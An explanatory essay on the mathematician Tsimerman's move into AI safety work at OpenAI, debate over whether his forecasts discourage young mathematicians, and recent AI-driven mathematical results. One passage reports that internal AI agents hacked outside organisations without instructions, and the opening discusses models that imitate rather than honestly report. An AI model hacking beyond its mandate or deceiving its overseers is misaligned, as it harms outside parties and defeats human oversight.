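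Researchers need another condition that rules out the imitator. They could favour the simpler reporter, for instance, but the imitator might be simpler if the system represents the world in a way that is hard to translate into human terms. A useful theorem would state conditions under which a training method always produces the honest reporter, and engineers would then have to show that a real system meets those conditions.

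Tsimerman described much the same difficulty in a September article from Be Giant, *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. He asked how anyone can work out from "the pile of numbers" inside a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions. He said nobody yet has the right ideas for building a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. He added that mathematicians are comfortable working on problems whose answers they don't know. He may be too hopeful about solving this one, but he doesn't think he has already solved it.

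### His work since August

Since August, Tsimerman has mostly been recruiting and explaining in public. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which he co-founded, will hold its first full research semester in January 2027. Hemmadi wrote that it aims to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for measuring AI's risks. The institute plans to run seminars and working groups like a university department, but to publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would take too long. Although Quanta Magazine had portrayed Tsimerman as wanting to be first, he told Be Giant that the institute's founders weren't interested in credit and would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before they opened.

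He has also taken the argument to wider audiences. One was at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, which brings prizewinning mathematicians and computer scientists together with young researchers. In the abstract of his short talk for the forum, *AI Safety and Mathematics*, he separated the technical problem from security and policy. He wrote that even if governments and companies get security and policy right, it is extremely complicated to make a superintelligent system act in ways people would consider safe or good. On 30 November, Time magazine published his opinion piece *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026), which presented mathematics as critical to understanding a technology's theoretical foundations rigorously.

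His research at OpenAI is much harder to assess. He has no publicly known safety results from there yet, which isn't surprising after a few months in a new subject. It is also unclear how he divides his time between the company and the institute. Be Giant described the institute as unaffiliated with any larger institution or company, but the institute is less independent than that suggests if its scientific director also works for OpenAI.

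### Inside the company or outside it

The best reason to work inside an AI company is access to its models and computing power. Rieger noted that in the weeks around the medal ceremony, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal AI agents had hacked outside organisations without explicit instructions. The public had to wait for the companies to announce this, but an employee may find out sooner and be able to study the model involved. Companies also have far more computing power than universities. Huxiu put the cost of a single large experiment at tens of millions of dollars, compared with yearly university computing budgets of a few million at most. Computing power matters less for someone trying to prove a theorem about honest reporters, because that work can start on a blackboard.

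Working inside OpenAI doesn't guarantee influence. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the company had put products ahead of safety. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Leike had worked on AI safety for years and led a team, so his experience is better evidence for the charge of naivety than anything the anonymous critics said. Tsimerman does have one advantage, because OpenAI knows that newspapers around the world would report it if he resigned in protest.

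Mathematicians who would rather stay outside AI companies have more options than they did a few years ago, though the funding is small. ARIA gives each of its 15 projects up to £500,000, or at most £7.5 million in total. In Toronto, the Fields Institute's Centre for Mathematical AI advertises two-year research posts in mathematics for AI safety. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. They recommended lasting partnerships between the three sectors, with AI safety among the aims, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). Unlike Weinreich, who refused entirely, they wanted the mathematics community to guide these partnerships.

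The experience of nine mathematicians in the autumn gives some evidence of how much outsiders can change. After the Fields medallists published their statement in September, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They instead created an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose members include Timothy Gowers, Ravi Vakil and Edward Witten. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stressed that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

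The group can only make recommendations. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of mathematical results. OpenAI published its 722 papers in October, and many mathematicians were furious. At the end of that month, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians*, reported that the company's chief executive had acknowledged the disruption to mathematics but said the work must continue. OpenAI asked outsiders how it should publish, but their objections didn't persuade it to stop. Nothing suggests that Tsimerman could have stopped it from the inside either.

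In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations that will assess the company's safety work from within. The organisations can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements weaken Tsimerman's argument that the best place to work on safety is inside a laboratory, because an assessor can now get some of an employee's access without taking a salary from the company. But Tsimerman wants to help find a safer way to build AI, and assessors mostly examine what a company has already built.

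The institute suggests that he isn't relying on OpenAI alone. If the company ignores him, the professors who come to the Bay Area in January can still work on the same problems and publish what they find. The critics in Philadelphia who called him naive did so more than a month before he announced the institute.

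## The charge that his forecast discourages young mathematicians

Michael Harris objected to Tsimerman's warnings as well as to his job at OpenAI. He told Scientific American that a Fields medallist who predicts the end of human mathematicians is "guaranteed to discourage people from going into mathematics".

Harris's version of the forecast, with no human mathematicians left in four years, is harsher than the one Tsimerman gave Quanta Magazine. Tsimerman predicted how good AI would be at mathematics, not how many mathematicians would be left, and the profession could change completely and still employ people. Harris may have been paraphrasing, or he may have heard a stronger version in conversation.

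His objection still holds, though, because a new doctoral student could find the accurate quotation just as discouraging. A student who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 would normally finish around 2031, years after Tsimerman expects AI to be better at the work.

### Tsimerman's reply, and his own students

Tsimerman replied that he wants to break the taboo on saying true but scary things. That is a good answer to anyone who would rather students didn't hear the forecast. Students are deciding whether to spend five years on a doctorate, so they have more use for an honest opinion than a tenured professor does.

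But the reply depends on the forecast being true, and Tsimerman has said that he is very uncertain. If he is wrong, people who give up mathematics because of him may find it hard to come back. Harris's remark covers only this risk, and not the risk that Tsimerman is right but says nothing, leaving students to train for jobs that won't exist.

At the press conference, Tsimerman said he wanted anxious students to keep learning "because you don't know how the world will turn out", according to Understanding AI. He also encouraged them to engage with AI.

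His decision to stop taking graduate students, or at least those who don't engage with AI, was more discouraging than that advice. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, wrote that Tsimerman did this because he didn't know how to guarantee them a research career. No supervisor could guarantee that. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) estimates that roughly 30% of mathematics PhDs get a permanent academic post, based on how many later supervise doctoral students, so most were always going to do something else. Turning students away makes sense only if AI also reduces the value of the training, or if Tsimerman no longer wants to supervise the old kind of project. One professor supervises few students, so the direct effect on mathematics is tiny.

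### What students said in Philadelphia

At a reception during the congress, Scientific American's reporter asked doctoral students whether they, like Geordie Williamson, would press a button to stop AI mathematics. Those who accepted the premise split about evenly. The reporter called the poll unscientific and didn't say how many people took part, so it shows little more than that both opinions were common there.

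The students agreed that AI would keep improving and that academic jobs would become scarcer. One, who wouldn't give his name, wished that "none of it happened" and was paying for an expensive Claude subscription to keep up. Denisse Escobar Parra of the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw nothing wrong with doing things faster. She expected fewer jobs but was willing to bet on getting one. About half the young people the reporter met were similarly confident, and some welcomed a higher bar.

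Naomi Sweeting, the new assistant professor at MIT, said AI was exposing a "class divide", with some people at the very top really excited and many with less job security really concerned. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon also told Understanding AI that mathematicians early in their careers are generally more anxious because they are less established. Emily Riehl, another mathematician at the congress, said access to the best models seemed to go mainly to well-connected people, most of them men.

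Opinion doesn't divide neatly by job security. Half of those students were hopeful, and 25 Fields medallists signed a statement against the companies' methods in September. But waiting two years to find out whether Tsimerman is right is riskier for a postdoc, who may have to find a job in that time, than for a tenured professor.

Students were worried well before July. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described widespread anxiety among graduate students when AI was still nowhere near solving major open problems. In March 2026, a doctoral student at Berkeley published *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*. It describes a meeting the year before where about 35 mathematicians brought research-level problems to test ChatGPT, which solved many of them within 15 minutes.

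### Weinreich, Chu and the call to resist

Max Weinreich drafted his essay between 24 July and 1 August, starting the day after Tsimerman's announcement. He opened it with an experiment and discussed Tsimerman later. Ronnie Cheng had finished a combinatorics paper and, before releasing it, gave the problem to an AI system called Danus. Danus wrote an equivalent proof without access to Cheng's. This alarmed Weinreich because most research mathematics consists of ordinary papers like Cheng's.

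He argued that a paper used to certify that its author had worked through a piece of mathematics and understood it completely, but that a paper written by AI does not, so hiring committees lose their main way of judging people. He also found it hard to see why anyone should pay a person to prompt a computer, or how to ask politicians for money if research no longer needs mathematicians.

Weinreich accused both Tao and Tsimerman of determinism, meaning the belief that mathematicians will have to use AI to stay current. He thinks mathematicians still have a choice. Departments could reserve some posts for people who avoid AI, and give more weight to papers written without it when awarding tenure. Such rules would be hard to enforce, since a committee can't easily tell whether a candidate used AI in private.

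Tasmin Chu, the Caltech doctoral student, wrote *Mathematicians need to act* after waking to the news that an OpenAI model had proved the existence of a non-sofic group, an object that group theorists had sought for years. Chu wrote that AI was already best at the manageable problems that supervisors give doctoral students to teach them how to do research. Chu expected talented young people to leave because they would believe they added no value, and quoted Tsimerman's May post in support. Chu also predicted that AI companies would recruit them into their safety departments "to solve the problems that they are actively creating".

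A week later, in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, Chu warned that early-career mathematicians "will leave en masse in the next 5 years" if the profession doesn't soon agree on reasonable norms. Chu proposed a moratorium on asking AI to prove new theorems, and a limit on how many papers a person may publish each year.

Chu's forecast is nearly the same as Tsimerman's. In the first essay, Chu expected AI to beat people at proving theorems, possibly within two to five years. If saying so discourages students, one of the companies' strongest critics is discouraging them too. Chu's answer was to organise, and others felt the same. Harris (2026) reported in *News, rumors, gossip* that graduate students at an August conference in Utah were in effect asking him how to join the resistance. Weinreich received about 150 emails in six weeks, leading to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about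 700 members by late September. Frightening news about a subject can evidently make some people defend it, which Harris's word "guaranteed" doesn't allow for.

### A survey of 268 people

The best figures on young mathematicians come from three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, who published *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* on 29 October. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026; roughly, "Young mathematicians lose heart: a survey from MIT's mathematics department"), they had planned a small questionnaire to support a letter to their own department. It spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 universities answered anonymously. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives the main results.

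| Question | Gloomier answer | More hopeful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | about 70% say lower | 9% say higher |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% expect it to be harder | 7% expect it to be easier |
| Motivation for research | 77% have less | 10% have more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The first row counts everyone whose chance of staying had fallen over the previous couple of months, so a person who went from 90% to 80% counts the same as one who had decided to quit.

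The respondents also chose themselves. Suppose that discouraged people were twice as likely to answer as everyone else. If their true share is *p*, the survey would find

2*p* / (2*p* + (1 − *p*)) = 0.7

which gives *p* ≈ 0.54. Even then, more than half of young mathematicians would be less likely to stay. The bias would have to be stronger than that to remove the majority.

DeepTech reports that more than half of the respondents would rather leave than do research that consisted only of digesting and explaining AI's proofs. Andrew Sutherland had wondered in July whether young people would want that job, and many seem not to. Asked why they chose mathematics, respondents put understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty ahead of solving problems. Tsimerman may still be right that many people do mathematics mainly to solve problems, but his own taste doesn't appear to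 be the most common.

### Jobs, budgets and visas

Ravi Vakil told Scientific American in July that graduate programmes in mathematics were accepting fewer students than in past years, though he gave no number. He also described massive funding cuts and a pullback on the visas that departments rely on to attract talent from abroad.

Tsimerman can't have had much to do with that decline. American departments make most of their offers by April, so they had chosen the students entering in autumn 2026 before his first post on X and before AI's most famous results. Money was already short in autumn 2025, when the National Science Foundation launched an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics while the budgets of its sister institutes were shrinking. Visas were a problem at the congress too. Ila Varma told Coda Story that most African mathematicians who tried to attend couldn't get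 one.

Vakil fears that the story of AI eating mathematics will become another excuse for budget cuts. *Understanding AI* mentions a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. A forecast like Tsimerman's could therefore lead officials to cut places for students, even if no student ever heard it.

Commenters under Woit's July post had the same worry. One suggested that politicians looking for savings would argue that AI can now do the research and cut grants, and that universities would then replace tenured professors with cheaper lecturers. Another asked what will happen to tenure when AI can produce most of the papers that academics publish to meet their targets. A respondent to the MIT survey compared $40,000 a year for a postdoc with $2,000 of computing for a professor.

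Geordie Williamson's argument that teaching will keep mathematicians employed is a partial answer. Engineers and doctors still have to learn mathematics, and he pointed out that smartphones and Google didn't make teaching it less valuable. Chu's account of undergraduates who hand in perfect homework written with AI and then do very badly in exams also supports him, because these students seem to need teachers more than before. But the commenter's cheap lecturers would be teaching too. Williamson's argument is a reason to expect teaching jobs to survive, but not the research time that has traditionally come with them. It is least reassuring for postdocs, whose posts exist mainly for research.

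Mathematicians are unsure how to hire in the meantime. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, asked committees to rewrite this season's job listings to name the work they expect to stay valuable. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts described junior applicants who don't know whether to join the rush for AI-assisted proofs or how a committee would judge them if they did. Huiberts recommended a practice common in Europe, where committees read three papers chosen by the applicant and ignore how many the applicant has published. That would reduce the reward for flooding journals, but committees still wouldn't know who had the ideas in the three papers.

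New funding is modest. In October the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians adapt. DeepTech quotes a commenter on Tao's blog who estimated that the sum would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and much of it is for other purposes.

### Did his words change anyone's choice?

No published evidence ties a student's decision to Tsimerman's forecast. The young mathematicians who have publicly explained their distress mostly blame what AI has already done. Chu blames the non-sofic group. In a July essay, Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student at the University of Victoria, described a spiritual crisis over AI's counterexamples to old conjectures. The essay drew nearly 1,300 likes and more than 400 comments within weeks, according to Harris.

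Tsimerman's words did spread. Chu quoted him, and Weinreich first learned of Tsimerman's views from his own family. But students were hearing much the same from many other people. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, a guide for students, noted that executives and employees of AI start-ups are vastly over-represented among people who announce the end of human mathematics. A Fields medallist is presumably more believable than they are, though perhaps less so once he works for an AI company. Others have told students the opposite. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, lists an October talk by Grant Sanderson called "There's never been a better time to go into math".

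The MIT survey can't separate these influences. Romero dates the change it measured from mid-July, and the period since then includes Tsimerman's announcement, the Jacobian counterexample, OpenAI's ten results of 1 August and its Navier–Stokes proof in September. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) includes the last three in its history of the year.

Applications for autumn 2027 will be the first test of the charge, because those students could have taken the events of July into account. The possible causes should affect applications in different ways.

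| Cause | What should change |
|---|---|
| AI discourages students | Applications fall, even from people who need no visa and at departments with steady budgets |
| Budget cuts | Departments make fewer offers, even if applications hold up |
| Visa limits | Fewer foreign students enrol, while home numbers hold up |

Even a clear fall in applications would show only that AI had put people off, not that Tsimerman's forecast had. To test the forecast's effect, researchers would have to ask applicants what changed their minds, or run an experiment. They could show one group of final-year undergraduates his forecast and another group a plain account of what AI has proved, then compare how many in each group apply.

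Meanwhile, many students are making up their minds about the profession without much help. In October, Lozano-Robledo (2026) wrote *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”*, a reply to an anonymous doctoral student's doubts about the profession's future. He urged tenured and tenure-track mathematicians in particular to read the student's post, because many other students share those doubts.

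## Can human problem-solvers still compete with AI?

Before Tsimerman received his medal, AI had shown that two famous conjectures were false, and he knew one of the cases firsthand. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found arrangements in which this count grows slightly faster than *n*, and he conjectured that nobody could do much better. More precisely, for any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01, the count should stay below *n* to that power once *n* is large enough. The model showed that this fails for some power above 1.

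Tsimerman, who helped check the disproof, had given up on the same approach because he judged it not worth the time. The model's success with it is evidence of persistence as much as of insight, and Gowers noted that the model also relied on earlier human work.

### The Jacobian counterexample, worked through

The other conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, was disproved on 20 July, when Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample on X. His offhand style gave Monash Lens the headline for its article, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

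The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. Near any point, such a map stretches or squeezes space, and its Jacobian determinant measures the change in volume there. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map reverses it. With one variable this is easy to prove, because only a formula like 5*x* + 2 has a constant non-zero slope, and it never gives the same value twice.

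The model Claude Fable found a map that takes three numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*P*, *Q*, *R*), where

- *P* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *Q* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- *R* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is much easier to compute with different variables. Let *u* = 1 + *xy* and *w* = 2 − 3*xy* − *x*²*z*. Wherever *x* isn't zero, the formulas become

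- *P* = (*u*² + *u* − *wu*³)/*x*²
- *Q* = (4*u* + 2 − 3*wu*²)/*x*
- *R* = *xw*

The change from (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*x*, *u*, *w*) has determinant −*x*³. The change from (*x*, *u*, *w*) to (*P*, *Q*, *R*) has determinant 1/*x*³ times

2 + (8 − 8)(*u*² + *u*) + (20 − 18 − 2)*wu*³ + (12 − 9 − 3)*wu*² + (9 + 3 − 12)*w*²*u*⁴ = 2

Multiplying the two determinants gives −2. A polynomial that equals −2 wherever *x* isn't zero equals −2 everywhere, so the map meets the conjecture's condition.

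The map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). Since *R* = 0 at each of them, either *x* or *w* is zero. If *x* = 0, the original formulas give *Q* = *y* and *P* = *z* + 4*y*², so the point is (0, 0, −1/4). If *w* = 0, then *Q* = 0 gives *u* = −1/2 and therefore *P* = −1/(4*x*²), so *x* is 1 or −1. Solving for *y* and *z* gives (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The map therefore has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. Leaving any extra coordinates unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension too.

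Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. They confirmed the counterexample the same day with Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean.

Terence Tao wrote in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample. Such a map consists of three polynomials with at most 120 adjustable coefficients each, but its Jacobian determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, and all of them have to be zero.

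Tao then explained where the map comes from. Multiply a linear expression by a quadratic one and you get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, so it arises in three ways, depending on which factor you treat as the linear expression. The image of the three points above corresponds to the cubic

*s*²*t* − *t*³/4 = *t*(*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2)

and each point corresponds to a choice of one factor. If the linear expression shares no root with the quadratic, a tiny change to the cubic can't confuse them, so nearby pairs still give different cubics. That is how the map can keep neighbours apart and still send three distant points to one place.

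The remaining step is to find a collection of these pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao found one by calculation, but wrote that he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why it works. His post is dated 21 July, so people understood most of the counterexample within about a day.

### August to December

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results. It signed them as a company, as it did with its October papers, so the bylines don't show who chose the problems or guided the model. When Quanta Magazine asked about a later paper, a spokesperson said it was the work of everyone at OpenAI. An OpenAI model also produced the proof that alarmed Tasmin Chu, which shows that a non-sofic group exists. A group is a system of symmetries, and it is sofic if shufflings of finite sets can approximate it as closely as you like.

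With OpenAI's result in September, Navier–Stokes became the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI's model proved that the equations for fluid motion can break down, and people had been looking for such breakdowns for years. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder that seemed to break a simpler set of equations, Quanta Magazine reported. The prize problem is harder partly because any outside force on the fluid has to be smooth.

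The Navier–Stokes result is a counterexample to the hope that smooth flows always stay smooth, but it required a proof that a particular kind of flow does not. OpenAI announced it a week after starting work, which suggests that its staff had little time to guide the model. But they started because of a rumour that others were close to a solution, which was useful information. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's on 20 November. The two experts, working with AI, had improved on the model's result within eleven weeks.

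The famous problem in that title is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved the same day. It limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula overestimates this by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count to, which for a trillion is a million. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about the zeros of the zeta function. He thought they all lie on one line, apart from some that don't affect the primes.

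AI approached the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in stages. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published by Anthropic in August, describes a failed attempt that still raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic posed the problem and guided the work, but the paper's author is Claude. By mid-October, OpenAI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version.

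Expert guidance still seems to have mattered for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge worked with Claude for months before the November proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. By contrast, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

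The proof is certainly correct. It is a Lean program of 17 million lines in 175,187 files, all of which Sutherland compiled without errors (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The next day, after several independent programs had checked the code, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it proves exactly the right statement (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

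Hardly anyone understands the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though. Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that the real length was 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. An expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short note about the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas. Mathematicians still want to understand the proof, and on 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

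Alessandro Masullo had been working on the same problem for more than a decade. He released a 940-page draft proof on the day of Alpöge's announcement, earlier than he had wanted to. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

Google's latest results needed less guidance. On 25 November it posted six papers that its system Cogentic had produced from the problem statements alone, without a mathematician's help, according to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* ("Google Research releases six mathematics papers completed by AI, covering number theory, game theory and graph theory"). One gives a method of factoring large numbers into primes that breaks a 1992 speed record for methods whose running time doesn't depend on unproved assumptions. The method is useless in practice because its running time grows much faster than that of the one people already use.

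On 2 December, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. For example, if you allow √−5, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Mathematicians measure this failure with a finite collection called the class group. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted in 1984 that, in systems built from square roots of negative numbers, the class group has an average of exactly two elements that give the identity element when five copies are combined. The identity element itself is always one of them.

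Mathematicians proved the same statement for three copies in 1971, but until this month they couldn't even show that the average for five was finite, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026; roughly, "Google's hidden Gemini 4 cracks a Fields-level problem in number theory"). Carlo Pagano of Concordia University was the only human collaborator. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the AI agents made the initial discovery and the later advances under his guidance. The 191-page paper should be far easier to learn from than Alpöge's code, but number theorists have had it for only a few days.

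### What AI has not done

People and AI are more evenly matched in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is the graph of a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank is the number of independent points needed to generate nearly all of its points with fractional coordinates. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reports that people took 18 years to make their last advance, to a rank of at least 29, and that Claude then found curves of rank 30 and 31 in August. Claude's search took days, Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*.

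By 17 October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li held the record again with a curve of rank at least 32, according to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026). The online record table gives the curve's equation, which has a 106-digit coefficient, and all 32 independent points (*Rank ≥ 32*, 2026).

Elkies and his colleagues used AI to win back the record. Quanta Magazine's November report, "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits", described the whole rise from rank 29 to 32 as the result of AI-assisted searches using a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI made his method much faster, and he was still among the best people to use it. Neither humans nor AI have settled whether ranks can grow without limit.

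Many other problems are still open, including four of the seven Millennium problems and most of Cohen and Lenstra's predictions. The two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture was still open when Tao wrote about the counterexample. OpenAI published nothing from its model on roughly nine in ten of the open problems it tried before its October release, though the remaining tenth is still an extraordinary number of results for a single release.

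### Counterexamples and sharper bounds

In July, a commenter under Woit's post wrote that AI's biggest results so far were limited to counterexamples, sharper bounds and better algorithms. The commenter argued that these results aren't deep but are psychologically hard for people, because nobody wants to spend six months looking for a flaw in a plausible conjecture. Another commenter replied that plenty of professional mathematicians do that and enjoy it.

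The first comment was a fair summary of the most widely known results up to July. Google's AlphaEvolve, for example, had tried 67 problems by the previous spring. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, Quanta Magazine reported. The unit distance and Jacobian results were both counterexamples.

It was out of date by November. Mathematicians had believed the Riemann hypothesis and the Cohen–Lenstra case before they were proved, and a few days before the Cohen–Lenstra proof, Google researchers had used Gemini 4 to prove the three-dimensional case of Hugo Hadwiger's covering conjecture. Boredom also can't explain why the Riemann hypothesis had stayed unproved, because generations of ambitious mathematicians had tried to prove it.

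The commenter's categories can also include more important results than they suggest. Some sharper bounds are trivial, but Google's factoring result was the first improvement in 34 years. The commenter may have been right about patience, though. Tsimerman gave up on the unit distance problem because he lacked the patience for it, and no person would write 17 million lines of Lean.

### Testing Tsimerman's forecast

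Tsimerman forecasts that AI will be better than mathematicians at doing mathematics by July 2028. "Better" could mean several things, and each would need its own test.

| Meaning of "better" | A test | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solves problems that the best mathematicians couldn't | Watch the famous open problems | Already true of several |
| Alone, beats mathematicians who don't use AI | Give both the same new problems and the same time | Probably true of many clearly stated problems |
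| Alone, does as well as AI with an expert guide | Run one model with and without experts | Doubtful for the hardest problems |
| Does the whole job, including choosing questions and inventing concepts | See which ideas mathematicians still use years later | Too early to judge |

The mathematician Kit Yates seems to have something like the first meaning in mind. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he suggested that people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them. He compared the proof to Move 37, an unexpected move by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. But Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, and AlphaGo had no expert suggesting where to play.

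Solving a few famous problems doesn't show that AI is "robustly superhuman", as Tsimerman expects it to be, because a company can choose which successes to announce. A fair test would use problems picked in advance, from papers too recent to have been in the model's training data, and would count the failures.

The third meaning matters most to working mathematicians, because it concerns whether they can still contribute to a proof. It is also hard to test. Suppose a model solves 10% of the problems alone and 15% with an expert's help. You would need about 400 problems in each group to be reasonably sure that the difference wasn't luck, and an expert can spend months on a single problem. OpenAI can run its model on 4,000 problems, but nobody can hire enough specialists to guide it through that many.

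Tsimerman's forecast looks more likely to be right than wrong if "doing math" means proving stated results. In about a year and a half, AI went from slightly improving known results to proving the Riemann hypothesis, and some of Google's latest papers needed no mathematician. The forecast has 19 months left to run, until July 2028. That is probably too soon to tell whether AI can do everything a mathematician does, because it can take years to learn whether a new concept is useful.

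An easier source of evidence would be the full record of how an expert and a model reached a major proof. Mathematicians could see which of the expert's suggestions mattered and whether a newer model needed them. Woit had asked for this kind of disclosure in September. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians have Alpöge's short note and the code.
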